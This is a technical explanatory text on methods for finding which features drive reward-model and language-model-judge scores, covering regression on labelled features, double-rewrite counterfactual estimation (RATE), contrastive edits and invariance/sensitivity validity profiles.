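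Including too many features in a regression can also mislead. If a reward model scores responses by length, adding a worked example raises the score by making the response longer. A regression that includes length will give worked examples a coefficient near zero, even though adding one raises the score.

Regression coefficients can also hide how features interact. If the four combinations of A and B in the earlier table are equally common, an ordinary regression gives each feature a coefficient of 1 whether either is enough or both are needed. When the features have to match, it gives each a coefficient of 0. Adding a term for the product A·B would distinguish the three rules, since its coefficient would be −2, 2 and 4 respectively. But 19 features have 171 such products and 87 features have 3,741, and combinations of three would add more.

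### SEAL

In *SEAL* (Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied regression to the full hh-rlhf preference dataset from Anthropic, which contains 160,800 pairs of conversations with an assistant. Annotators were instructed to prefer helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4-turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. Revel and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because the preference labels are meant to record them, and call the other 17, such as eloquence and sentiment, spoiler features.

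They then scored all the conversations with two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. Developers had trained the earlier model on three other datasets, and the later one on those three plus hh-rlhf. For each model, the researchers regressed the reward on the features, with a separate constant for each pair to take out whatever the two conversations share, which is most of their text. They dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5, the usual cut-off, which means that the other features account for more than 80 per cent of its variance.

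They call each coefficient a feature imprint. The later model's imprint for harmlessness was 2.09, so a harmless response scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other labels, on a scale where rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The longer first version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), lists the imprints along with how common each feature is:

| Feature | Imprint, earlier model | Imprint, later model | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
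|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 32.4% | 26.6% |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Honesty and coherence have negative imprints even though they are more common in chosen responses. The negative imprint for coherence is not enough to conclude that the reward model penalises it, because incoherent responses are seldom helpful. A comparison at equal helpfulness therefore probably depends on a few unusual responses, and the helpfulness coefficient may already include most of the benefit of coherence.

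The later model scored the response the annotator chose higher in 74 per cent of pairs, up from 57 per cent for the earlier model. In the other 26 per cent, it scored the rejected response higher, even though it had been trained on these pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. In 8 per cent of all pairs, the earlier model matched the annotator's ranking but the later model did not.

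Many of these failures may come from the annotators' labels. GPT-4-turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73 per cent of pairs. Where they favoured one, it was the annotator's choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but only 34 per cent of the pairs that both ranked incorrectly. Revel and colleagues think that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. But agreement between two language models doesn't prove the annotators wrong, since both models may have the same biases.

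To test robustness, Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B reword a random 1 per cent of the pairs, changing vocabulary and grammar but keeping the meaning. They kept only responses whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Among the other labels, only changes in sentiment predicted which pairs the model newly got wrong. When the chosen response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new error rose by roughly 10 to 13 per cent. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, although eloquence has a larger imprint than sentiment (0.81 against 0.77). The sample was small, so the test could have missed a real effect of eloquence, but a large imprint evidently doesn't guarantee a visible effect when wording changes.

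The eloquence labels are doubtful. *SEAL* reports that when Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B relabelled 1 per cent of the data, their labels agreed well with GPT-4-turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, somewhat less well on helpfulness, and in places not at all on sentiment and eloquence.

### Attribute weights for reward models and judges

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that about 72 to 73 per cent of the responses in hh-rlhf are refusals, whereas an earlier study of the same dataset, using GPT-4-turbo, found 4.8 per cent. The two studies must be labelling quite different things as refusals, so a coefficient for "refusal" from one would be weak evidence about refusal in the other.

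Oprea and Bâra also used features as extra inputs to reward models, rather than regressing finished scores on them. They added four features, which were length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity between prompt and response. Their best model's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.74 to 0.84. They attribute the gain largely to interactions, because each feature on its own hardly differs between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses are only 16 characters longer on average.

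The paper's figures point more towards overlap between the features than interaction. Added alone, length raised the ROC-AUC by 0.03, toxicity by 0.06, refusal by 0.02 and similarity by 0.05. These gains sum to 0.16, but all four features together added only 0.10. If the features worked mainly in combination, we would expect the joint gain to exceed the sum. A feature can also be useful when its averages are similar for chosen and rejected responses, since the chosen response could be slightly less toxic than its partner in most pairs while the two distributions nearly coincide. The features may still interact, but showing this would require comparing models with and without interaction terms.

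In other work, the weighted sum is the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a language model rank responses and score them on rubric items, then fits weights to the items so that the weighted sum reproduces the rankings. For two of the three language models tested, the resulting reward agreed with neural reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness about as often as those reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on other evaluations, so a weighted sum that works in one domain may not work in another.

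The largest study of this kind concerns language-model judges. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked about each attribute in both orders of the two responses, which took 182.7 million calls to the models. For each judge they then fitted

P(judge picks response A) ≈ σ(b + w · d),

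where d lists which response the judge found stronger on each attribute, w holds the weights and b is an intercept.

Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons, excluding two judges that were strongly swayed by response order. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 between halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.609. For example, Gemma-4-31B's choices gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B's gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Differences in perception also contributed to the disagreements, since judges that picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent of the time.

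Weights can be stable without being causal. A confounder present throughout the dataset will produce the same misleading weight in both halves. A judge that likes a response for one reason may also rate it higher on other attributes, even when asked about each separately. Cao and colleagues write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

The researchers add that they chose a linear formula for simplicity, and that judges may weigh attributes differently from query to query or combine them in other ways. The fits predict about 82 per cent of the judges' choices, so such differences could explain some of the rest. A further experiment gives this some support. When the researchers adapted four judges to external labels using all the training data, fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, beat refitting the attribute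 weights for three of them. For Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the labels was 72.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 69.5 per cent after reweighting. But fine-tuning can change how a judge assesses attributes as well as how it combines them, so the result doesn't show that nonlinearity caused the difference.

Weights also depend on how researchers measure the attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more in their ratings of AI responses. The estimated link was 0.00 when attributes were measured by simple properties of the text, but 0.85 when they were measured by how other participants perceived each AI model. A near-zero coefficient may therefore reflect a poor measure of something people care about.

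### Regression as a screening method

Regression can check many features with modest effort. *SEAL* used one round of labelling for both reward models, and the same labels would work for any other reward model that can score the same conversations. The comparison between models is also fairly clean, because both regressions used the same responses and labels, so a change in these can't explain the rise in the harmlessness imprint from −0.85 to 2.09. Training on hh-rlhf moved the scores in favour of responses that GPT-4-turbo labels harmless. Controlled edits are needed to tell whether harmlessness itself moved them or something that goes along with it, such as a cautious tone.

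For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that plain differences in means were much larger than estimates from rewritten responses for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. A researcher who followed up only the largest differences would spend time on exaggerated effects and might overlook sentiment. Some features with small coefficients are therefore worth including in controlled tests, especially where there is reason to suspect an interaction or a poor label. An unlabelled feature has no coefficient, and its effect may be included in the coefficient of another feature.

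## Counterfactual pairs and their imperfections

Regression compares existing responses, so it can correct only for features that somebody has labelled. Counterfactual pairs can avoid this limitation. We change one feature of a response and have the reward model score both versions. If the versions differ in nothing else, the difference in score is the effect of that feature. In practice they nearly always differ in other ways, and much of the work on this method is about handling those differences.

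### Effects on responses with and without the feature

Let X be a prompt from some dataset, Y(1) a response that has the feature, and Y(0) the same response without it. The average treatment effect of the feature on the reward is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where "treatment", a term from medical trials, means having the feature. Real data contains only one version of each response, so somebody has to write the other.

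We can also take this average over part of the dataset. Over the responses that originally had the feature, it measures how much reward they would lose without it (the effect on the treated). Over the responses that lacked the feature, it measures how much reward they would gain with it (the effect on the untreated). The overall effect is the average of these two, weighted by the size of each group.

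The two effects can differ greatly. The earlier reward model adds 2 points if a response contains a warning about side effects, a referral to a doctor, or both. Suppose that half the responses contain the warning, and that a referral appears in 90 per cent of those but in only 10 per cent of the rest. Deleting the warning lowers the score by 2 points only in the 10 per cent of cases with no referral, so the average effect on responses with the warning is 0.2 points. Adding the warning raises the score by 2 points in 90 per cent of the responses that lack it, so the average effect on that group is 1.8 points. The average over all responses is 1.0 point, which is not close to the effect in either group.

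Real edits can be just as lopsided. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The response saying that it has none scores 3.6, and the response saying that it has four scores −3.1. Editing the wrong response to clarify the context and avoid misunderstanding raised its score by 5.56, but removing the clarification from the right response lowered its score by only 0.33. The first edit may well have also corrected the mistake about the legs, since it is hard to clarify what a MacBook is without doing so.

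Which average effect to measure depends on the question. For example, a developer who worries that a policy will learn to add a feature needs to know the average effect of adding that feature to responses that lack it.

### Making the pairs

People can edit responses by hand. Reber and colleagues mention a set of restaurant reviews in which human editors changed how a reviewer described one aspect, such as the ambience. An editor who understands the text can leave the remarks about the food alone. But editing by hand is slow, and editors also have habits that can lead to unintended changes. Someone asked to make a response more polite may also correct its spelling.

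A program can also make the edit by rule. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) examines what sways panels of language-model judges, and some of its edits add markup or swap the order of two responses without changing a word. A rule gives exact control over the text, but it works only for features that a program can find and change, which are mostly features of form.

Even a precisely controlled edit changes the wording of a text along with the feature being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, which changed the answer of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1 per cent of cases, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the first rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They propose comparing each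 edit with paraphrases that alter the same share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The comparison can still detect real effects, since it revealed a clear gender bias in how models guess occupations from biographies. They tested language models, but reward models could be sensitive to wording in the same way.

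For features such as sentiment or helpfulness, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the response. This is cheap and works for any feature they can describe. Reber and colleagues spent about 60 dollars to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. However, the rewriter may also make unintended, or off-target, changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treats rewrites as approximations.

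Off-target changes can be large. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts, and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated the four measures as coordinates, so each request was a direction for the text to move in. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the Llama models they tested, the median share of movement at right angles to the request was 0.718. That is about 46 degrees off course, so the unrequested movement was roughly as large as the requested movement. Each request covered three of the four measures, so some of the error comes from changing those three in the wrong proportions. Telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

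Some features don't apply to every response. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the response asks whether the user wants to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square, so it has no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, it asks whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) to work with imperfect rewrites. It has five steps:

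1. Label each response as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Have a language model reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result so that the feature is as it was at the start.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

Comparing an original's score with its rewrite's mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of the rewriter's other changes. The comparison therefore uses the scores of two rewrites and not the original's. The rewriter's habits affect both scores, so their effects can cancel.

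In the typo experiment from the previous section, for example, the feature under test is whether a review begins with a vowel, and the researchers had misspelt 30 per cent of the words in the reviews that do. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed "It wsa" so that the review began with "Great", but it also corrected the typos without being asked. The second rewrite restored the opening but not the typos.

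| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "It", has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Begins with "My", has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, the opening vowel seems to lower the first review's score by 2 points (−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0), but that difference is the penalty for typos. With two rewrites, the vowel's estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

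The other review also contains an off-target change. "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. Both rewrites make the girlfriend an ex, so her new status cannot explain a difference between them.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right effect on average, and settles on it as the sample grows, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting. The second is that they add to the reward without interacting with the feature. We can then write the reward as f(W) + g(ξ), where W is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ξ stands for whatever the rewriter may alter by accident, such as spelling. (The function f may also depend on the prompt and on things that rewriting never alters, such as the topic.) For a response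 that starts with the feature, RATE computes

[f(1) + g(ξ₂)] − [f(0) + g(ξ₁)],

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ belong to the first and second rewrites. If both come from the same distribution, the two g terms cancel on average and leave f(1) − f(0). A single rewrite leaves g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁) in the estimate, where ξ₀ belongs to the original. That remainder has no reason to average zero, because people don't spell like GPT-4o.

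Length can easily break the first assumption. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each useful fact, takes off 0.5 for a passage of filler and ignores the number of words. A long response with four facts scores 4. The rewriter shortens it by dropping two facts, which lowers the score to 2. When it lengthens the response again, it adds filler instead of the missing facts, so the score falls to 1.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 4 − 2 = 2 points for length, while RATE gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The true effect is 0, and the two estimates have opposite signs.

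The same thing happens in real rewrites. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, the response begins by listing what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. The negative version lists what it is "unable to" do, and the second rewrite returns to what the degree offers. The reward model ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109. RATE would attribute the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version also makes a different claim and probably no longer answers the question. Only the negative version has this off-target change, so comparing the rewrites can't cancel it. In another example, GPT-4o was supposed to make a request for clarification more positive but answered the user's question instead. The second rewrite was still an answer, so most of that change would cancel.

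The first assumption also requires the first rewrite to remove all of the original's quirks. Suppose typos lower a response's score by 2 points and each rewrite corrects half of those that remain. The penalty is then 2 for the original, 1 for the first rewrite and 0.5 for the second. If a feature has no effect, comparing a response that has it with a single rewrite gives an estimate of −1. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives +0.5, which is closer to zero but still wrong.

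The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model gives 1 point for formal language only when the spelling is correct, and all the responses contain typos. Making one of these responses more formal would not change its score. But GPT-4o corrects the spelling in both rewrites, so RATE gives an effect of 1 point, which is correct for the rewritten responses but not for the originals. When a feature's effect depends on how polished the text is, RATE measures that effect in the rewriter's prose rather than in the original responses.

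Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that RATE can work at all. Its estimates may also be close to correct when the assumptions hold only roughly.

### Tests where the answer is known

We can't check RATE against the truth for most features, so Reber and colleagues built cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the typo experiment, the single-rewrite estimate and the difference in means both moved further below zero as the share of misspelt words grew, while RATE stayed close to zero.

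They also treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Its score should depend on whether a film review is positive, not on its length. They started with a balanced set of more than 9,000 reviews and changed it in steps until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The difference in means grew with this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate began near zero and drifted slightly negative, while RATE stayed near zero throughout.

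A third experiment estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. The true effect should be positive, and it should not change when the researchers strengthen the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The difference in means grew with that correlation, but both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

These experiments show that RATE resists correlations in the data, but they are easier tests of its assumptions because the features were chosen so that the errors should cancel. GPT-4o should correct no more typos when it removes an opening vowel than when it adds one, and Reber and colleagues expected no interaction between the vowel and the typos. It is less certain that the errors cancel for features like helpfulness. The HelpSteer experiment can't show whether they do, because an off-target change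 that always accompanies helpfulness would bias every estimate by about the same amount, and the line would still be flat.

### Is length bias an artefact?

RATE estimates much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than plain differences in means do. Reber and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB, explanations from the ELI5 dataset and responses from HelpSteer. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. If they are right, some attempts to correct it have been misdirected. NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases in an existing model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. According to RATE, length bias improved less than the difference in means suggests, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

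Some of the earlier evidence is open to this criticism. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), for example, reports strong correlations between reward and length. To see what RATE removes, we can look at eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print with ArmoRM's scores. Four were short at the start and four were long. These are the averages:

| Starting answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
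|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer) | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they illustrate how rewriting can affect scores. The short answers gained 0.029 when GPT-4o lengthened them and lost only 0.004 when it shortened them again. Polish may explain this, since GPT-4o turned one carelessly typed list about computer drives into tidy bullet points. But lengthening may also have added information that remained after shortening. The long answers lost 0.009 when shortened and did not recover when lengthened again, as we would expect if shortening removed useful content and lengthening added words without restoring it.

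How to interpret the small estimates depends on what length bias means. If it means a preference for more words with the same content, RATE should discard a gain that came from polish or information, and the estimates support Reber and colleagues. But they don't rule out that longer answers earn higher rewards in practice, because longer answers usually contain more. Even if a reward model scores only content, a policy trained against it could still produce steadily longer answers.

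Other evidence suggests that some preference for verbosity remains. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting on responses to 100 questions and tested four reward models and three language-model judges. These models preferred the verbose version in 60.1 per cent of cases, where indifference would give about 50. For responses with lists, the figure was 89.5. A win counts the same at any margin, so a 60 per cent win rate is compatible with a small average effect. And their sample pair for verbosity is not a matter of words alone. The short response says that exercise improves heart health, builds muscle and reduces stress, while the long one adds jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels. (They also asked people to judge the pairs, which matters when deciding whether such a preference is a fault.)

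Dividing responses into long and short can also hide an effect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the relation between length and reward is nonlinear. If a reward model scores 150-word responses above 50-word ones but 800-word responses below 400-word ones, the average effect of length may be near zero even though length affects the score in both ranges.

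Plain comparisons exaggerate the effect of length. For the reward models and datasets in the study, it is plausible that most of the bias is an artefact, in the narrow sense of the term, but the evidence doesn't establish this for reward models in general.

### Edits that reverse a preference

An average can't show why a reward model preferred one particular response. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for edits that would have reversed the preference. They call an edit that reverses it a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. For each edit, GPT-4o picks out the words that bear on one attribute, such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity, and then makes the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring response better. Each response gets fifteen edits, one for each attribute.

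Jiang and colleagues compare two OpenAssistant reward models, apparently the same two as in *SEAL*. In one example, both models score a response that declines to give private information about a phone number above one that tries to identify the number's owner. Making the cautious response worse in appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness reversed the earlier model's ranking. Only the changes to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the later model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the later model has a more trustworthy basis for its ranking.

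The number of reversals is weak evidence for this, because a reversal depends on the original margin between the two scores as well as on the edit's effect. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 reverses the preference if the margin was 0.3 but not if it was 3. The earlier model may have had smaller margins. Jiang and colleagues also rank attributes by how much each edit changed the score, which partly avoids the problem.

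Adding up reversals over many comparisons gives a flip rate for each attribute. On data about harmlessness, the later model's preference reversed most often when edits affected harmlessness, avoidance of the question, sensitivity or neutrality. This fits the fact that it was the only one of the three models tested that was trained on that data. The result also fits the rise in the harmlessness coefficient in *SEAL*. Unlabelled confounders can distort regression results, while rewrites can change attributes they weren't meant to change. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

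But a reversal may have little to do with the attribute that GPT-4o was supposed to change. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o make fifteen random edits without naming any attribute. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one edit reversed the preference:

| Dataset | Higher-scoring response, attribute edits | Higher-scoring response, random edits | Lower-scoring response, attribute edits | Lower-scoring response, random edits |
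|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 76% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 81% | 84% | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 86% | 39% | 5% |

For the higher-scoring response, random edits did about as well as attribute edits on two of the three datasets. The random edits changed the meaning more, so the comparison isn't exact, but a good response is evidently easy to spoil. Attribute edits were much better at lifting the lower-scoring response, though some of that may be general improvement. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) prints a template for edits in the style of Jiang and colleagues, with instructions to make the weaker response better than the other response, as well as better on the attribute.

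He and colleagues tested contrastive explanations more strictly. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o chose three attributes from the fixed list. Only 19 to 23 per cent of these attributes, depending on the reward model, both raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. He and colleagues were promoting a rival method that generates its own hypotheses, but the low figures are still a reason not to accept an explanation after testing an edit in only one direction.

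Chance also affects local and average answers differently. Random rises and falls in score caused by wording tend to cancel in an average of signed differences, but any one of them can reverse a close preference in a single comparison. However, an effect that averages to zero, like that of formality under the matching rule, may still have decided many individual comparisons. A developer investigating one bad verdict needs the local answer, but that answer doesn't show how the reward model will treat other responses in general. Jiang and colleagues also note that there is no guarantee of finding an edit that reverses a given preference.

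### Judging the edits

Reversing a RATE rewrite provides a partial check on it. If GPT-4o changed only the feature, the scores should return to where they started. Reber and colleagues compared ArmoRM's scores for original responses with its scores after two rewrites for sentiment, and the distribution had shifted, which revealed off-target changes. But scores can return to where they started even if a rewrite changed more than the feature. The response about the criminal justice degree went from 0.107 to 0.039 and back to 0.109, so it would pass this check, although the first rewrite had reversed its claim.

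Shin and Sala use programs to check that the specified content has survived editing, and keep only the texts that pass. Such checks can't catch changes that nobody thought to list. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that judging it is ultimately subjective, though they found it fairly easy to judge by reading the results.

He and colleagues used language models to judge the edits. GPT-5-mini made the edits for 50 pairs of responses, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored them from 1 to 10. Both judges gave average scores above 9, whether the edits added a behaviour or removed one. Random edits scored between 1.8 and 4.2, so the judges could at least recognise a bad edit. But GPT-5-mini was scoring its own edits, and both models come from the same company and may overlook the same changes.

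In one example from this evaluation, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the behaviour to add is answering directly before giving context. The original response rambles about mammals, suggests at one point that cattle have wings, and then says that they are not naturally capable of flight. GPT-5-mini put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit moved the answer to the beginning, but it also made the answer clear for the first time. Whether the edit was clean depends on whether clarity counts as part of answering directly, which is a judgement we can't make from the two scores.

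## Testing both what should and what should not move the score

Even with a clean edit, a change in score can be good or bad, depending on what we edited. The score should fall if we change 84 °C to 100 °C in the Mont Blanc response, but it should stay the same if we only put the explanation into bullet points. We have to test both kinds of edit because a reward model that ignores formatting may also ignore errors.

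### Sorting edits by the correct verdict

Chen and colleagues call an edit construct-preserving if it leaves the correct verdict unchanged and construct-changing if it doesn't, regardless of the edit's size. Replacing one number makes the Mont Blanc response wrong, while rewriting the whole response as a list may leave it just as accurate.

The same edit can belong to either family, depending on the criterion:

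| Edit to the Mont Blanc response | Criterion: accuracy | Criterion: politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 84 °C becomes 100 °C | Construct-changing | Construct-preserving |
| "Look it up yourself next time" goes at the end | Construct-preserving | Construct-changing |
| The explanation becomes a bulleted list | Construct-preserving | Construct-preserving |

Helpfulness, the usual construct for a reward model, is harder to test. People disagree about whether a correct but rude answer is less helpful. Until somebody settles that question, we can't say whether the score should move when the tone changes.

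The pairing goes back to *CheckList*, Ribeiro and colleagues' 2020 method for testing the behaviour of language systems. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move it in a known direction. For a program that rates airline reviews, an invariance test might swap one city for another, which shouldn't affect the rating, and a directional test might add a complaint, which shouldn't raise it. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers studying language-model judges adopted invariance tests but neglected directional ones, although RM-Bench's inserted factual errors come close to a directional test for reward models.

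### The validity profile

Write J(x) for a judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) for the text after an edit. Chen and colleagues describe the judge by two rates:

S = P[J(T(x)) = J(x)] over construct-preserving edits,

R = P[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)] over construct-changing edits.

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity, and a perfect judge would score 1 on both. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless and both average 0.5, so the average doesn't show which failure a judge has. More generally, a judge that changes its verdict with probability p, whatever the edit, has S = 1 − p and R = p, which sum to 1. Only a sum above 1 suggests that the judge distinguishes edits that matter from those that don't.

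The value of one rate does not limit the value of the other. Suppose developers correct a judge's bias toward lists, and S rises from 0.80 to 0.95. R may have risen, stayed the same, or fallen because the judge now responds less to everything.

R also depends on how readily a judge changes its verdict. R is like a medical test's detection rate and 1 − S is like its false alarm rate, so comparing judges by R alone is misleading if one raises many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a grade and convert it to a verdict with a threshold. Varying the threshold gives a curve of S against R, and they compare judges where S is at least 0.90.

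### Seven judges on scientific claims

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Scope edits make the claim cover more cases, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Strength edits make the claim more definite without changing which cases it covers, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". The study covers seven judges and four domains but does not report results by domain.

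One language model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked that they changed only what they should, and the judges came from neither family. Three people decided whether each edit had made a claim exceed its evidence. They labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two of them agreed 85.2 per cent of the time on average. Filtering by their labels left 246 of the 288 construct-changing edits and 96 of the 190 construct-preserving edits in the test.

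Human labels proved necessary. An earlier version also required the checking model to agree that an edit widened the claim, and the model rejected all twelve verified strength edits. Each time, it detected the change but classified it as unimportant. Other language models would probably score too high on a test made only of edits that one language model recognises.

The table shows how often the seven judges changed their verdicts on average:

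| Edit | Kind | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Construct-preserving | 8.4% |
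| More formal wording | Construct-preserving | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Construct-preserving | 2.9% |

Overall, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges were nearly six times as likely to change a verdict when they should as when they shouldn't, so they respond to the construct. But they still missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdict.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, with R = 0.561 at S = 0.917. When it graded the same sentence again, it gave the same grade only 41 per cent of the time. But random changes of grade would also affect construct-preserving edits, and only 8.3 per cent of those changed its verdict, so noise can't explain most of its sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, with R = 0.093 at S = 0.979. The comparison is a little unfair to Scout because its invariance was well above the required 0.90, presumably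 because no looser threshold brought it closer to 0.90.

Scope edits changed 38.3 per cent of verdicts and strength edits 26.2 per cent, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.2 to 18.9). The gap had the same sign for all seven judges, though for one it was only 0.3 points. The two groups overlap, since removing a condition, a strength edit, changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits did. Chen and colleagues also found, after the fact, that a different grouping of the edits explained more of the variation. These judges do seem to miss something about hedges and intensifiers, but "strength" may not be the best name for it.

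The high S is also incomplete, because it leaves out length, the most studied shortcut in reward models. The design for this construct included two edits meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but the annotators couldn't agree that the claim stayed the same. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. Even after Chen and colleagues filtered out such phrases, one annotator thought that a gloss changed the claim in 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two almost never did. The researchers then had to drop both edits under their own rules.

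R is probably an underestimate, because a judge can lower its grade without crossing the threshold. The study also used mostly small models to judge single scientific claims, so we can apply its method to reward models, but not its numbers.

### From verdicts to rewards

A scalar reward model has no verdict to keep or change. Almost any edit moves its score by some small amount, so if we required the score to stay exactly the same, nearly every reward model would have S close to 0. We have to decide how large a change counts. For a response y to a prompt x, let

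δ = r(x, T(y)) − r(x, y)

be the change in score, and let t be the threshold. Then

S(t) = P[|δ| ≤ t] over construct-preserving edits,

R(t) = P[δ < −t] over edits that make the response worse.

R(t) counts only falls in the score. If a reward model scores the Mont Blanc response higher after an edit makes the temperature wrong, R(t) doesn't count the change, because the score moved in the wrong direction. For edits that improve a response, we would count only rises.

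Suppose ten construct-preserving edits change the score, up or down, by 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2. Ten edits that introduce an error lower it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4.

| Threshold t | S(t) | R(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

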